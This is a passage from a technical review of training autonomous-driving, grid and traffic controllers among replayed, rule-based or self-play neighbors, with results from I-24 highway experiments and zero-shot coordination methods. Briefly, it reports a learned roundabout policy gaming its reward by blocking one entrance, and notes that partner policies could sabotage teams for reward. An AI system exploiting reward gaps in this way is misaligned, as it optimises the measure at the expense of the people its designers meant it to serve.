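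All these tests used replayed neighbors, because Yadav and Meisen did not want errors in the neighbor model to affect the measurement. This gave the replay-trained version the advantage of familiar neighbors, which makes the gains from reactive training more impressive. But the tests can't show whether any version negotiates better with a driver who responds.

Their results also show how much a model can learn from practicing among replayed neighbors. When replanning every second, a version trained only on recordings, without practice in simulation, had collisions in 2.74% of cases. Practice among replayed neighbors reduced this to 2.24%, and making half the neighbors reactive reduced it to 2.00%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from letting the model experience and correct its own mistakes, which did not require reactive neighbors.

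### The case for recordings

Replay is also faster to run than reactive simulation, and the recorded behavior is certainly human. Yu and colleagues chose it for their benchmark because making every road user in a crowded intersection reactive would be too slow for large-scale testing, and because they consider existing reactive models immature. They argue that these models can become unstable in dense intersections and that no robust criteria exist for judging whether the interactions are realistic. A bad reactive neighbor could be worse than a recording, at least for a controller that stays close to the recorded course.

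Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, make a stronger argument, that their method needs neighbors who do not respond. DriveMLP is a small neural network that learns by reinforcement learning to follow a recorded human expert. If δ is its distance from the expert's position and κ is the distance the expert traveled in the last step, the position part of its reward is approximately

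$$r^{\text{pos}} = e^{-\delta/(3\kappa)}.$$

The reward is 1 when the car is exactly where the expert was, about 0.72 when it is one step's travel away and 0.37 when it is three steps away. A similar term compares the car's speed with the expert's and counts for 30% of the total.

This reward assumes that the expert's course still suits the traffic. If the policy slows down and a responsive neighbor pulls in ahead, following the expert's course could cause a collision. In replay, the neighbor keeps to its recorded path, so the expert's course stays clear and the policy can learn to return to it. With this reward, designers don't need to write separate rewards for progress, comfort and speed limits.

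A controller trained among neighbors that do not react can still drive well among neighbors that do. After training only with replayed traffic, DriveMLP scores 90.4 in replay and 86.5 with IDM cars on the same 1,118 scenes. Flow Planner, the best earlier imitation planner in the comparison, scores 90.4 and 83.3. On another standard nuPlan test set, DriveMLP scores slightly higher with IDM cars than in replay, at 87.1 against 86.4. When Canevaro and colleagues trained the same network simply to copy the expert's actions, it scored only 53.6 in replay and 32.4 with IDM cars.

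This defense is narrower than the results might suggest, because it follows from the choice of reward and not from any advantage of replayed neighbors. CaRL rewards the car for how much of the route it completes, which means the same thing whatever the neighbors do. Even a comparison with a recorded expert can apparently stay useful when some neighbors react. Yadav and Meisen also trained their model to return to the recorded course, and for most replanning rates it did best when half of its neighbors were reactive. Their neighbors head for recorded positions, which keeps the scene close to the original and probably explains why the recorded course remained a useful reference. The reference seems to lose its value gradually as the scene changes, not as soon as one neighbor responds.

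Canevaro and colleagues accept that their reward is only meaningful near the expert's course, and they end a training episode when the car leaves the road, hits something or deviates too far. But their test for deviation only compares speeds. When the expert is moving faster than 1 meter per second, the policy may drive at any speed from zero to twice the expert's. It could stop while the expert drove on, and the episode would continue until a replayed car hit it or the scene ended. The position reward would be close to zero by then, which discourages stopping, but the policy would still be learning from neighbors whose recorded behavior no longer fit the situation.

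How far replay training falls short depends on the type of scene. With IDM cars, DriveMLP's score drops from 95.0 to 83.7 near several other vehicles, from 97.3 to 88.7 when following a car, and from 88.6 to 74.1 when starting a left turn. Diffusion Planner loses about as much near several vehicles, so the training method that helps DriveMLP overall hardly helps there. DriveMLP loses almost nothing in lane changes, though one would expect the neighbors' reactions to matter a great deal in those scenes.

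Canevaro and colleagues also show DriveMLP failing to cross an intersection that is clear only briefly. A policy that has never encountered a driver who yields might well fail in this way, although they did not test that explanation.

Replay is easier to defend for a car directly ahead, as with the truck in the previous section, but it is a much worse model of the car behind. Researchers used recorded lead vehicles to train cruise controllers for I-24 in Tennessee.

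### Fixed grids and recorded markets

Power engineers often represent the rest of the grid by an *infinite bus*, a voltage source whose voltage and frequency stay constant whatever the connected device does. A bus is a connection point, and "infinite" refers to its unlimited ability to supply or absorb power. In the standard textbook model, a generator with internal voltage E connects to an infinite bus of voltage V through a reactance X, which represents the line between them. If the generator's voltage is an angle δ ahead of the grid's, it delivers the power

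$$P = \frac{EV}{X}\sin\delta.$$

Two constants, V and X, represent every other generator, regulator and inverter on the grid. Neither comes from a recording, but the neighbors are as static as in log replay because V does not depend on what the generator does.

This approximation is excellent for a small device on a strong grid. When a device changes its reactive power, the voltage at its connection point shifts by a fraction roughly equal to that change divided by the grid's short-circuit capacity there, a standard measure of grid strength. A change of 10 megavolt-amperes shifts the voltage by about 0.5% where the capacity is 2,000 megavolt-amperes and by about 5% where it is 200. Engineers can represent the weaker grid with a larger X, which gives the right size of voltage change at the device's terminals but leaves out the other controllers that measure the change and correct it after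 a delay.

The single-farm simulations of West Murray had this weakness. With the grid fixed, they missed an oscillation that appeared once the engineers added the neighboring farms, just as the simulation with a replayed neighbor misses one in the last row of the voltage example. A fixed grid can also make an acceptable design look inadequate, because a farm that corrects the voltage slowly may seem too slow alone when its neighbors would have made most of the correction.

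*Market replay* is the trading version of log replay. The simulator feeds recorded orders and cancellations into a reconstructed order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell at each price. The trading program adds its own orders, but everyone else's arrive exactly as recorded. The replay therefore leaves out the program's *market impact*, the way its own trading moves the price. This omission matters little when the program's orders are tiny compared with normal trading, but it matters more as they get larger.

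Suppose the book has 300 shares on offer at $10.00 and 500 at $10.01. A program that buys 600 takes all of the first offer and 300 shares of the second, at an average of $10.005. If the simulator then returns to the recorded book, the program can buy another 600 at the same average a second later, and 6,000 in ten rounds. Real sellers might notice the demand and withdraw or raise their offers. If the price rose by one cent after each round, the 6,000 shares would cost an average of $10.05, or $270 more in total. A program trained on the replay would learn to buy quickly, which would move the real price most.

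A simulator that removes the purchased shares from the book avoids this mistake but creates another, because later orders in the recording may depend on those shares. The recording may show two traders exchanging shares that the program has already bought, just as replayed cars may drive through the spot where the learned controller has stopped.

Market replay can also make patient trading look less effective than it is. If the program offers to buy at $9.99, the replay completes the trade only if someone in the recording was already willing to sell at that price. A real seller might have seen the new offer and accepted it. Developers can add a formula that moves the price against the program's own trades, but the simulated market then always responds by the same rule.

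## Human-driver models in training for mixed traffic

A neighbor that always responds by the same rule can still be useful if the rule gets the important responses right. Traffic researchers have often tried this for *mixed traffic*, which combines automated and human-driven cars. They train automated cars among simulated human drivers who all follow one formula. Their goal is to smooth *stop-and-go waves*, in which dense traffic repeatedly slows down and speeds up although nothing blocks the road. The braking and accelerating waste fuel, and a few automated cars that drive more steadily might lead the human drivers behind them to do the same.

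The formula is usually the IDM, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017), in *Flow*, a toolkit for training traffic controllers, use it in this form:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a_{\max}\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + \max\left(0,\; vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{\max} b}}\right).$$

Here v is the car's speed, s is the gap to the car ahead, and Δv is how much faster the car is moving than the one ahead. On an empty road only the first two terms matter, and the car accelerates until it reaches its desired speed v₀. The third term makes it brake when the gap is smaller than the desired gap s*, which is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance the car covers in its preferred time gap T, and an extra margin when it is approaching the car ahead. The margin depends on a comfortable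 braking rate b.

Wu and colleagues set v₀ to 30 m/s, T to 1 second, s₀ to 2 m, a_max to 1 m/s² and b to 1.5 m/s². Suppose a car drives at 15 m/s, 20 m behind a car doing 13 m/s. Its desired gap is 2 + 15 + 12.2 = 29.2 m, so its acceleration is 1 − 0.06 − 2.14 = −1.2 m/s², which is moderate braking. If the car ahead were doing 15 m/s, the desired gap would be 17 m and the driver would accelerate gently, at 0.2 m/s².

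### Waves that grow from car to car

A line of cars is *string unstable* if a small change in the first car's speed grows with each car behind it. This can happen even when each car is individually stable, meaning that its driver returns to a steady speed afterwards. For example, the first driver brakes slightly, the second brakes a little more, and a driver farther back has to stop.

For small disturbances, three sensitivities describe a driver's response. Let the driver's acceleration rise by α for each extra meter of gap, fall by β for each extra meter per second of the driver's own speed, and rise by γ for each meter per second by which the car ahead is faster. If the leader's speed swings back and forth at frequency ω, the follower's swing is larger by a factor |G|, where

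$$|G(\omega)|^2 = \frac{\alpha^2 + \gamma^2\omega^2}{(\alpha - \omega^2)^2 + (\beta+\gamma)^2\omega^2}.$$

This never exceeds 1 if

$$\beta^2 + 2\beta\gamma \;\ge\; 2\alpha.$$

Drivers who react strongly to the gap ahead tend to amplify traffic waves, while drivers who react to the difference in speed tend to damp them. With Flow's parameter values, the IDM amplifies waves below about 18 m/s. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) chose parameters for their simulated drivers that give the same threshold, so that waves would grow in slow traffic as they do on real highways.

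By the same formula, a wave with a period of about 24 seconds at 4.8 m/s grows by at most 3% per car, but it doubles over 24 cars. The benefit of an automated car therefore depends heavily on how the simulated drivers behind it respond. Suppose the automated car halves a wave before it reaches 24 followers, and the fuel wasted is roughly proportional to the square of the speed swing. With identical driving, the automated car then saves about 4.5 times as much fuel if each follower amplifies the wave by 3% as it does if each follower damps it by 3%.

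Engineers can calibrate the IDM by adjusting its parameters until a simulated driver reproduces a recorded one, for example by minimizing the squared error in the gap. But a recording of steady driving provides little information about whether the driver amplifies waves, because at a constant low speed the IDM keeps a gap of about s₀ + vT whatever the values of a_max and b. Doubling a_max to 2 m/s² leaves this gap unchanged, but at 4.8 m/s it makes the simulated driver damp waves instead of amplifying them. Engineers therefore need recordings of drivers speeding up and slowing down for a useful calibration.

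### One automated car on a ring road

In a Japanese experiment, 22 people driving around a 230-meter circle produced stop-and-go waves without any outside disturbance. A ring makes string instability easy to see. On an open road, each car affects only the cars behind it, so a wave moves back along the line and away from the car that started it. On a ring, the first car follows the last, so the wave feeds back to the car that started it and grows again.

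Researchers later repeated the experiment with 21 human drivers and one automated car that followed a hand-written rule. The waves disappeared after the car switched to the rule, and a U.S. Department of Transportation summary reports up to 40% lower fuel consumption than with the waves. Because the other drivers were human, the effect does not depend on the IDM.

Wu and colleagues reproduced the set-up in simulation and trained the automated car's controller instead of writing its rule by hand. The other 21 cars followed the IDM with random noise added to their accelerations. The controller's only inputs were its own car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and that car's relative speed. Its reward combined the average speed of all 22 cars with a penalty for accelerating. For the first 75 seconds of each 300-second episode, the automated car also followed the IDM so that waves could form. The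 length of the ring varied between 220 and 270 meters from one episode to the next, so the controller trained at different traffic densities.

Training took six million simulated steps, or about six hours on three processors. The controller removed the waves and brought traffic close to the best possible steady speed, even on rings somewhat shorter or longer than those in training. On a 260-meter ring, the best possible steady speed is 4.82 m/s, while the hand-written controller FollowerStopper reached only 4.15 m/s. Controllers trained without the acceleration noise still worked when Wu and colleagues added it in testing, so this kind of variation mattered little.

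However, "near-optimal" here means near the best speed the simulated drivers allow, and that speed depends on the driver model. The 22 cars are each 5 meters long, which leaves an average gap of 6.82 meters on the 260-meter ring. An IDM driver aims for a gap of 2 meters plus the distance traveled in one second, so the best steady speed is 4.82 m/s. If drivers preferred a time gap of 1.5 seconds, it would be about 3.2 m/s.

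Wu and colleagues also noticed that their simplest learned controller left the largest gaps. Large gaps do no harm on a single-lane ring, but on a multi-lane road other drivers could move into them.

### A roundabout in a model city

*Simulation to Scaled City* (Jang, Remer and colleagues, 2018) moved a learned traffic controller from simulation to physical vehicles at 1:25 scale. Two groups of cars approached a roundabout from the west and the north. An automated car led each group, with three IDM cars behind the western leader and two behind the northern one. In simulation, the western leader learned to slow down and let the northern group enter first.

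Researchers trained one policy normally and another with random noise added to its observations and accelerations. They then tested both in a model city without further training. The baseline comes from a single trial in which every car followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), while the other results are averages of three trials.

| Controller of the two leading cars | Average time | Longest time |
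|---|---|---|
| IDM | 15.71 s | 23.99 s |
| Learned without noise | 15.68 s | 20.62 s |
| Learned with noise | 14.81 s | 18.68 s |

The policy trained without noise often mistimed its approach and sometimes caused collisions and pile-ups. Under the policy trained with noise, the leaders consistently slowed down at the right time. The difference in behavior was clear, although Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the trials were few and nearly identical.

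This experiment tested transfer to different vehicle dynamics and sensors much more than transfer to different neighbors. As in simulation, the "human" cars in the model city followed a version of the IDM, so the policy faced real delays and friction but no real drivers. Noise helped it cope with the delays and friction, but the results don't show whether noise would also have helped with a driver who refused to yield.

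The simulated traffic can distort the reward. In the same project, the policy learned to block one entrance so that cars on the other route could drive fast. The simulator did not count the speed of cars still waiting to enter, so the queue did not lower the reward. Jang and colleagues stopped this by penalizing very low speeds.

### Training controllers for Interstate 24

Work then moved to a real highway, I-24 near Nashville, Tennessee, for which Lichtlé and colleagues trained controllers with two neighbor models at once. The car in front of the automated one replayed speeds recorded on the highway, while 24 IDM cars followed behind. Replay suits a car directly ahead, and it also avoided tuning a large traffic simulator to reproduce the waves on I-24.

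The policy received its own speed, the gap, the leader's speed and an estimate of traffic conditions farther ahead. A separate rule made the car brake whenever a collision seemed less than six seconds away, and another made it accelerate when the gap reached 120 meters or six seconds of travel, whichever was longer.

In this one-lane simulation, the followers affect the automated car's reward but not its motion. The reward's main term is the average energy use of the automated car and the 24 cars behind it. Almost all of this average comes from IDM cars, so the policy learns to drive in the way that saves the most energy when followers obey the IDM formula. If real drivers respond differently, a different policy might be best for them.

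Lichtlé and colleagues tested the controller with 200 simulated cars on six recordings not used in training. The gains below are increases in miles per gallon when 4% of the cars are automated, compared with traffic consisting entirely of IDM cars. Traffic is mostly free-flowing in recording 1 and has many stop-and-go waves in recording 6.

| Recording | Without lane changes | With lane changes |
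|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| 6 | 20.0% | 15.4% |

The lane-change model sets the probability that other cars cut in, based on the gap and the leader's speed. Lichtlé and colleagues fitted it to I-24 data but used it only for testing, so during training the controller could open a large gap without another car cutting in. In testing, lane changes reduced the average gain from 11.1% to 9.2%. They halved the gain on recording 5 and reduced it by about a quarter on recording 6, but increased it on the first two recordings.

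These are gains in distance per gallon, so the 15.4% on recording 6 means about 13% less fuel for the same distance. The controllers also reduced traffic flow by 5% in that case. Part of the saving comes from waves that were not in the leader's recording. The IDM cars added them in the baseline simulation, as the model's string instability would predict. The comparison is fair within the simulator, but it does not show how much fuel the same cars would save on the road.

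### One hundred cars in real traffic

From November 14 to 18, 2022, a consortium called CIRCLES drove 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues on I-24, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the test as an open-road field experiment in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*. The cars drove along a 14.5 km stretch, and the consortium aimed to smooth traffic waves to save fuel and to increase traffic flow through bottlenecks, as *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles* explains.

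The neighbors were now thousands of ordinary drivers. I-24 MOTION, a system of 276 cameras along 4.2 miles (6.8 km) of highway, recorded them. Software turned the video into a trajectory for each vehicle, so researchers could measure the speeds of all cars, not just the fleet's.

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* reports measurements in which a single car in one of the four lanes reduced oscillations over time and the speed differences among surrounding vehicles. This is evidence that one car can influence real traffic. It is not evidence that a policy trained among IDM drivers can do so, because the car followed an explicit mathematical rule.

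Fuel use is harder to measure because cameras record only motion. The project aimed to improve the energy efficiency of highway traffic by at least 10%. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) explains that the project's evaluation relies heavily on models that calculate each vehicle's energy use from its motion, and compares such models with measurements from real vehicles on a test stand. Even with a good energy model, researchers still need to estimate how the other drivers would have driven without the fleet. On a highway, that estimate has to come from another day, another place or another model.

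Comparing days is risky because the share of congestion that control could remove can vary widely. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) estimated this share under ideal speed control, using I-24 MOTION data from the same corridor in the two weeks after the test. On the eight congested days, the estimate ranged from 17% to 89%, equivalent to 0.5 to 2 minutes per vehicle over 5.6 km. Two of those days were almost identical by the usual measure, total time spent on the road (655 and 634 vehicle-hours). With this much variation, the same controller could look excellent or useless depending on which five days it was tested. These estimates come from a traffic model, so they describe the potential improvement rather than the fleet's actual effect.

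Researchers now have far more recorded waves to work with. Lichtlé and colleagues trained on four recordings, whereas *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) generated more than 500,000 trajectories from nine weeks of I-24 traffic in 2024. More recordings would give a controller a better range of leaders, but would not by themselves show how drivers behind a wave-smoothing car respond to it.

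### Learned speed limits on the same highway

A different learned controller has operated on I-24 since March 8, 2024. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this controller, which sets the speed limits on electronic signs at 67 overhead gantries along 17 miles of highway. Each gantry uses a copy of the same policy, which chooses a limit of 30 to 70 miles per hour every 30 seconds and takes account of the limit planned for the next gantry downstream.

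Drivers are also neighboring controllers here, and the most important part of their model is whether they obey the posted speed limit. Zhang and colleagues assumed in training that only 5% would comply, because they expected low compliance on the real highway. They trained the policy on eight gantries along a simulated seven-mile stretch, then tested it in a larger simulation with 34 gantries and other compliance rates before deploying it.

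On the highway, several hand-written rules can override the policy. One keeps the posted limit close to the actual speed of traffic, even though this rules out some unusual ways of damping waves. At gantries with the standard 70-mile-per-hour maximum, the rules left the policy's choice unchanged about 98% of the time westbound and 97% eastbound. The eastbound figure fell to 87% during the afternoon rush hour. Across all 67 gantries, including those with lower local maximums, the averages were 81% westbound and 87% eastbound.

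Zhang and colleagues also compared 10 samples of simulated observations with 10 samples from real rush hours. The real days differed more from the simulation than from one another, but the policy still posted acceptable speed limits. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the policy is robust, but the evidence is limited because a policy can post acceptable limits without reducing congestion or crashes. The requirement to keep posted limits near the actual speed of traffic probably also makes the system less sensitive to errors in the driver model, because a sign that mostly follows the traffic can do little harm if drivers respond unexpectedly.

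A follow-up, *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025), uses individual trajectories from I-24 MOTION to evaluate how well the signs warn drivers in advance. This is closer to what a driver model has to predict, which is what people do after they see the sign.

### How real drivers differ from the formula

*EnduRL* (Poudel, Li and Heaslip, 2023) checked the IDM directly against I-24 data, using 172,000 accelerations of vehicles that were following another vehicle. Only 68% of these accelerations were between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s², compared with 92% for the IDM with noise and its usual parameters. Real vehicles accelerated and braked at up to 3 m/s².

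Some of this difference could come from the parameters, which Poudel and colleagues took from a textbook and did not fit to I-24. But the formula itself rules out strong acceleration, because its second and third terms can only subtract from 1. Without noise, an IDM car never accelerates faster than a_max, which is 1 m/s² here. The formula does not limit braking. In the earlier example, closing in at 5 m/s instead of 2 would make the driver brake at 4.7 m/s². But IDM drivers rarely need to brake this hard because they respond immediately and don't get distracted.

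The formula also has no input for the kind of car ahead. Suppose some drivers distrust an automated car and stay two seconds behind it instead of one. With Flow's other values, a driver at 4.8 m/s would then damp waves instead of amplifying them. Drivers who learned that automated cars brake gently might follow more closely, which would make the waves grow faster. The simulations of Wu, Jang, Lichtlé and their colleagues could not show either change, because their simulated drivers follow the same rule behind any car. A controller could change its neighbors' policy just by being recognizable, and the π_N used in training would no longer describe them.

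### Adding real accelerations to simulated drivers

EnduRL keeps the IDM but interrupts it ten to thirty times in every six minutes, making a simulated driver briefly accelerate or brake at a rate drawn uniformly from −3 to 3 m/s². Poudel and colleagues based the number and duration of these interruptions on the I-24 data. But drawing the rates uniformly makes strong acceleration and braking much too common. Only a sixth of the interruptions fall between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s², where about two thirds of the real accelerations lie. The interruptions also occur regardless of the situation, so a driver might accelerate hard toward a stopped car.

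*CARL* (Poudel, Li and Li, 2024), which is unrelated to CaRL, the planner from the previous section, addresses the second problem. When the gap is less than 5 meters, a small neural network trained to imitate the recorded I-24 drivers sets the size of the interruption from the driver's speed, the gap and the leader's speed. At larger gaps, CARL draws the acceleration at random, as EnduRL does. The simulated driver's interruptions therefore depend on the automated car at short gaps, where mistakes are most dangerous.

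Both projects also trained new controllers, which use a second neural network to predict whether congestion ahead is forming or clearing. The table gives the flow in vehicles per hour on a ring of 22 cars, with the interruptions switched on. Each cell lists the EnduRL result first and the CARL result second. With only IDM drivers, the flow was 986 in EnduRL and 988 in CARL.

| Automated share | Earlier learned controller | New controllers | Simple cruise control |
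|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,060 / 1,048 | 1,272 / 1,242 | 1,036 / 1,031 |
| 20% | 654 / 791 | 1,378 / 1,336 | 1,148 / 1,166 |
| 40% | 338 / 456 | 1,448 / 1,430 | 1,444 / 1,426 |
| 60% | 280 / 556 | 1,524 / 1,473 | 1,454 / 1,448 |

The earlier controller reproduces Flow's, which learned as the only automated car on the ring. At a 5% share, there is still only one automated car, and it slightly improves traffic flow despite the interruptions. When copies of it make up 20% of traffic, traffic flow falls well below that of human drivers alone. The interruptions occur in both cases, so they cannot fully explain the drop. Having several copies on the ring seems to cause it, as with the two voltage regulators that each learned a gain of 1 alone and then oscillated together.

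The new controllers avoid this collapse, partly because Poudel and co-workers trained additional cars to follow an automated leader in a group. The controllers' advantage at high shares therefore doesn't come only from better human models. At 40%, a simple cruise control without learning achieves almost the same flow.

It is also unclear how much the more realistic drivers helped in training. In the abstract of *EnduRL*, Poudel and colleagues say they included the real acceleration profiles in training, but in the method section they describe assigning these profiles to drivers during testing. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that earlier controllers are sensitive to such disturbances than that training with the disturbances produces better controllers.

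The choice of driver model can reverse the ranking of two controllers, so a developer who tests only with the plain IDM may choose the one that does worse in more varied traffic. Poudel, Li and Li compared an earlier controller with a new one designed for efficiency, using one automated car. Among undisturbed IDM drivers, traffic moved at 4.88 m/s with the earlier controller and 4.37 m/s with the new one. With 30 minutes of interruptions, it moved at 3.35 m/s with the earlier controller and 3.95 m/s with the new one.

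Safety improved too, but the main gains in safety and flow came from separate controllers. At a 5% share, the controller trained for safety raised the shortest time to collision (the time until two cars would collide if neither changed speed) from 1.8 to 8.0 seconds. It drove more slowly than the controller trained for efficiency.

### When the neighbor is also a cruise control

Many cars that drive near a learned controller already have *adaptive cruise control*, which keeps a time gap to the car ahead without the driver using the pedals. Wu and colleagues call it an early form of mixed traffic. It drives more regularly than a human, but its rule depends on the manufacturer and the gap the driver selects.

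The simple cruise control in EnduRL's comparison sets its acceleration to

$$0.3\,(s - hv) + 0.4\,(v_{\text{lead}} - v),$$

where h is the time gap, 1 second in this case. For this rule, the condition for damping waves becomes 0.3h² + 0.8h ≥ 2. The left side is only 1.1 at one second, and a slow wave would grow by as much as 9% per car. At about 1.6 seconds the condition holds. A driver who presses the button for a longer gap could therefore turn the same product from a neighbor that amplifies waves into one that damps them. Any delay between a command and the car's response makes damping harder. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) includes such a property, the engine's inertia, among the vehicle parameters of a wave-damping task, along with mass, drag, engine output and tire grip.

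This calculation covers small waves in a line of identical cars and can be wrong in other conditions. In EnduRL's simulations, nine cars with these cruise controls among 13 IDM cars calmed traffic on the ring after 690 seconds, which the formula does not predict. To test an actual product, engineers must run a line of cars with the system switched on, vary the first car's speed, and compare its speed swings with those of the last car.

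Cruise controls can also cause errors in a controller trained on human traffic. EnduRL's congestion predictor observes cars up to 50 meters ahead, and none of these were automated during its training. On a simulated road that narrows from eight lanes to two, the predictor became less accurate as the share of automated cars increased, because they accelerated and kept their distance differently from IDM drivers. Traffic flow peaked at 2,340 vehicles per hour when 40% of cars were automated and fell to 2,034 at 60%. This was still above the 1,652 with IDM drivers alone, but the cars used much more fuel.

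## Training with populations of partner policies

Wu and colleagues trained a controller as the only automated car on a ring. It slowed traffic badly once copies of it made up a fifth of the cars. Self-play trains a controller alongside copies of itself from the start, so developers don't have to write a driver model. But copies that learn together can come to rely on conventions that no other controller or human driver follows.

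### How self-play produces private conventions

A *convention* is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, such as driving on the left rather than the right, and it works only if everyone follows it. Self-play rewards a policy for matching copies of itself, so training tends to settle on whichever convention it finds first.

The voltage example has this property if two regulators train together and each has its own gain. Any two gains that add up to 1 remove a disturbance in one step, so training could end at 0.5 and 0.5, at 1 and 0, or at 0 and 1. Suppose training run A ends with gains of 1 for regulator 1 and 0 for regulator 2, and run B ends with the reverse. Each pair removes a disturbance in one step, but the table shows the results of *cross-play*, in which policies are paired with partners they did not train with.

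| | Regulator 2 from run A (gain 0) | Regulator 2 from run B (gain 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator 1 from run A (gain 1) | Deviation gone in one step | Deviation flips sign forever |
| Regulator 1 from run B (gain 0) | Deviation never shrinks | Deviation gone in one step |

If one policy controls both regulators with the same gain, the only optimal gain is 0.5, so regulators from any two runs work together. Conventions cause problems only when a task has several good solutions that are incompatible with each other.

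Policies trained from different random starting points do not always learn different conventions. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) used a task in which two agents earn a reward for meeting at any one of four landmarks. They produced five sets of four self-play policies. On average, the four policies in a set favored only 2.8 different landmarks, and in one set all four favored the western one. A controller that trains with that set gains little reward by going anywhere else.

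Working with unfamiliar partners without practicing together is called *zero-shot coordination*. Much of the research uses Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which two cooks fetch onions, fill a pot and serve soup. The cooks divide a shared job, as two regulators on one line do.

Most remedies have two stages. Developers first build a population of K partner policies π₁, …, π_K and freeze it. They then train the final policy π to do well on average with partners from the population:

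$$\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\pi, \pi_k).$$

The methods differ mainly in how they build the population.

### Old checkpoints and rewards for being different

In *Fictitious Co-Play* (FCP), which Strouse and co-workers published in 2021, developers run self-play several times and save versions of each policy, called checkpoints, early in training, halfway through and at the end. A new policy then trains with a partner drawn from these checkpoints. Teiletche and colleagues used four runs with three checkpoints each, for 12 partners.

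FCP mostly varies partners' skill, because an early checkpoint is less skilled than the finished policy but usually follows the same convention. In the voltage example, a regulator whose gain ends at 0.5 might pass through 0.1 and 0.3 during training but never reach 1.2. Teiletche and colleagues found a similar lack of variety in Overcooked, where their self-play cooks mostly handled onions. A policy trained with these cooks' checkpoints put almost no onions in the pot, and it earned nothing with partners who only served soup.

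*TrajeDi*, introduced by Lupu and co-workers in 2021, rewards the population for producing different trajectories. If p_k is the probability distribution over partner k's trajectories and p̄ is the average of these distributions, the bonus is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k),$$

where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a distribution is. The bonus is zero if all partners behave identically and reaches ln K if their trajectories never coincide. But different trajectories can follow the same strategy. Two cooks who only carry onions may take different routes, and a population of such cooks would teach the final policy nothing about a partner who serves.

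Maximum-entropy training, or MEP, compares actions instead of whole trajectories. In *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021), Zhao and co-workers train the partners in parallel and reward them for the entropy of the population's average policy π̄. As Teiletche and colleagues explain, this entropy has two parts:

$$H(\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(\pi_k) + \mathrm{JSD}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K).$$

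The first part rewards randomness in each partner and the second rewards disagreement between partners. The total does not show how much each part contributes. If one driver always passes on the left and another always on the right, their average policy has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. Two drivers who each pick a side by coin toss give the same value, although their policies are identical.

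MEP also trains the final policy with difficult partners more often than easy ones. It ranks the partners from easiest to hardest and, in the version Teiletche and colleagues used, draws each one with a probability proportional to its rank. With four partners, the probabilities are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Training therefore gives more weight to the policy's worst results than it would with uniform sampling, but the policy still trains only with partners in the population.

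### Partners that require different responses

A new partner is useful to the final policy only if it requires a different response. In *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022) call other variation superficial. In their illustration, several partners take different routes to landmark A, and the best response to all of them is to go to A. If some partners head for A and others for landmark B, their paths may vary less, but they require two responses.

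The same distinction applies to regulators. If twenty neighbors all had a gain of 0.5 and differed only in small random ripples in their output, the best gain for controller 1 would be 0.5 with every one of them, even though they would look varied. Two neighbors with gains of 0 and 1.2 require gains of 1 and −0.2 from controller 1, respectively.

Rahman and colleagues' method, BRDiv, trains a separate best response for each partner. It estimates the return for every combination of partner and best response in a table like the one for the two regulators, which has 400 entries for 20 partners. Training favors populations in which each best response does well with its own partner and badly with the others. In their experiments, a policy trained with the resulting partners did better with unfamiliar, near-optimal partners than policies trained for diversity of actions or trajectories.

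The restriction to "near-optimal" matters because real drivers make mistakes. BRDiv also has no information about which conventions exist outside the simulator, so it finds solutions that are incompatible with one another whether or not any real neighbor uses them.

A partner rewarded for incompatibility can also earn that reward by making any team fail on purpose. CoMeDi, a 2023 method by Sarkar and co-workers, guards against this while adding partners one at a time. Each new partner earns reward for working well with its own copy and loses some for working well with the most compatible existing partner. It also trains in episodes that it starts with that existing partner, until at a random moment it takes over both roles. Only the reward after that moment counts, so sabotaging the task earlier makes that reward harder to earn.

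Another way to get different behavior is to give the partners different goals. HSP, also from 2023, uses randomly drawn weights to reward or penalize each partner for events such as picking up a dish. One partner may end up fetching dishes and another filling the pot. The designer must choose the list of events, so the population cannot include preferences about events left off the list.

### One network with many driving styles

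*Reward conditioning* applies the same idea within a single network. Cusumano-Towner and co-workers used it in Gigaflow, a self-play system for driving that they published in 2025. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained a similar policy and describe the method in detail. At the start of each episode, every car draws a list c of ten numbers, most of them weights on parts of its reward. The network receives c as an additional input, and training maximizes

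$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\big[J_c(\theta, c)\big],$$

where J_c is the return under the reward that c defines. A car that draws a small penalty for collisions learns to take risks, while one that draws a large penalty learns to avoid them. All of them use the same weights θ.

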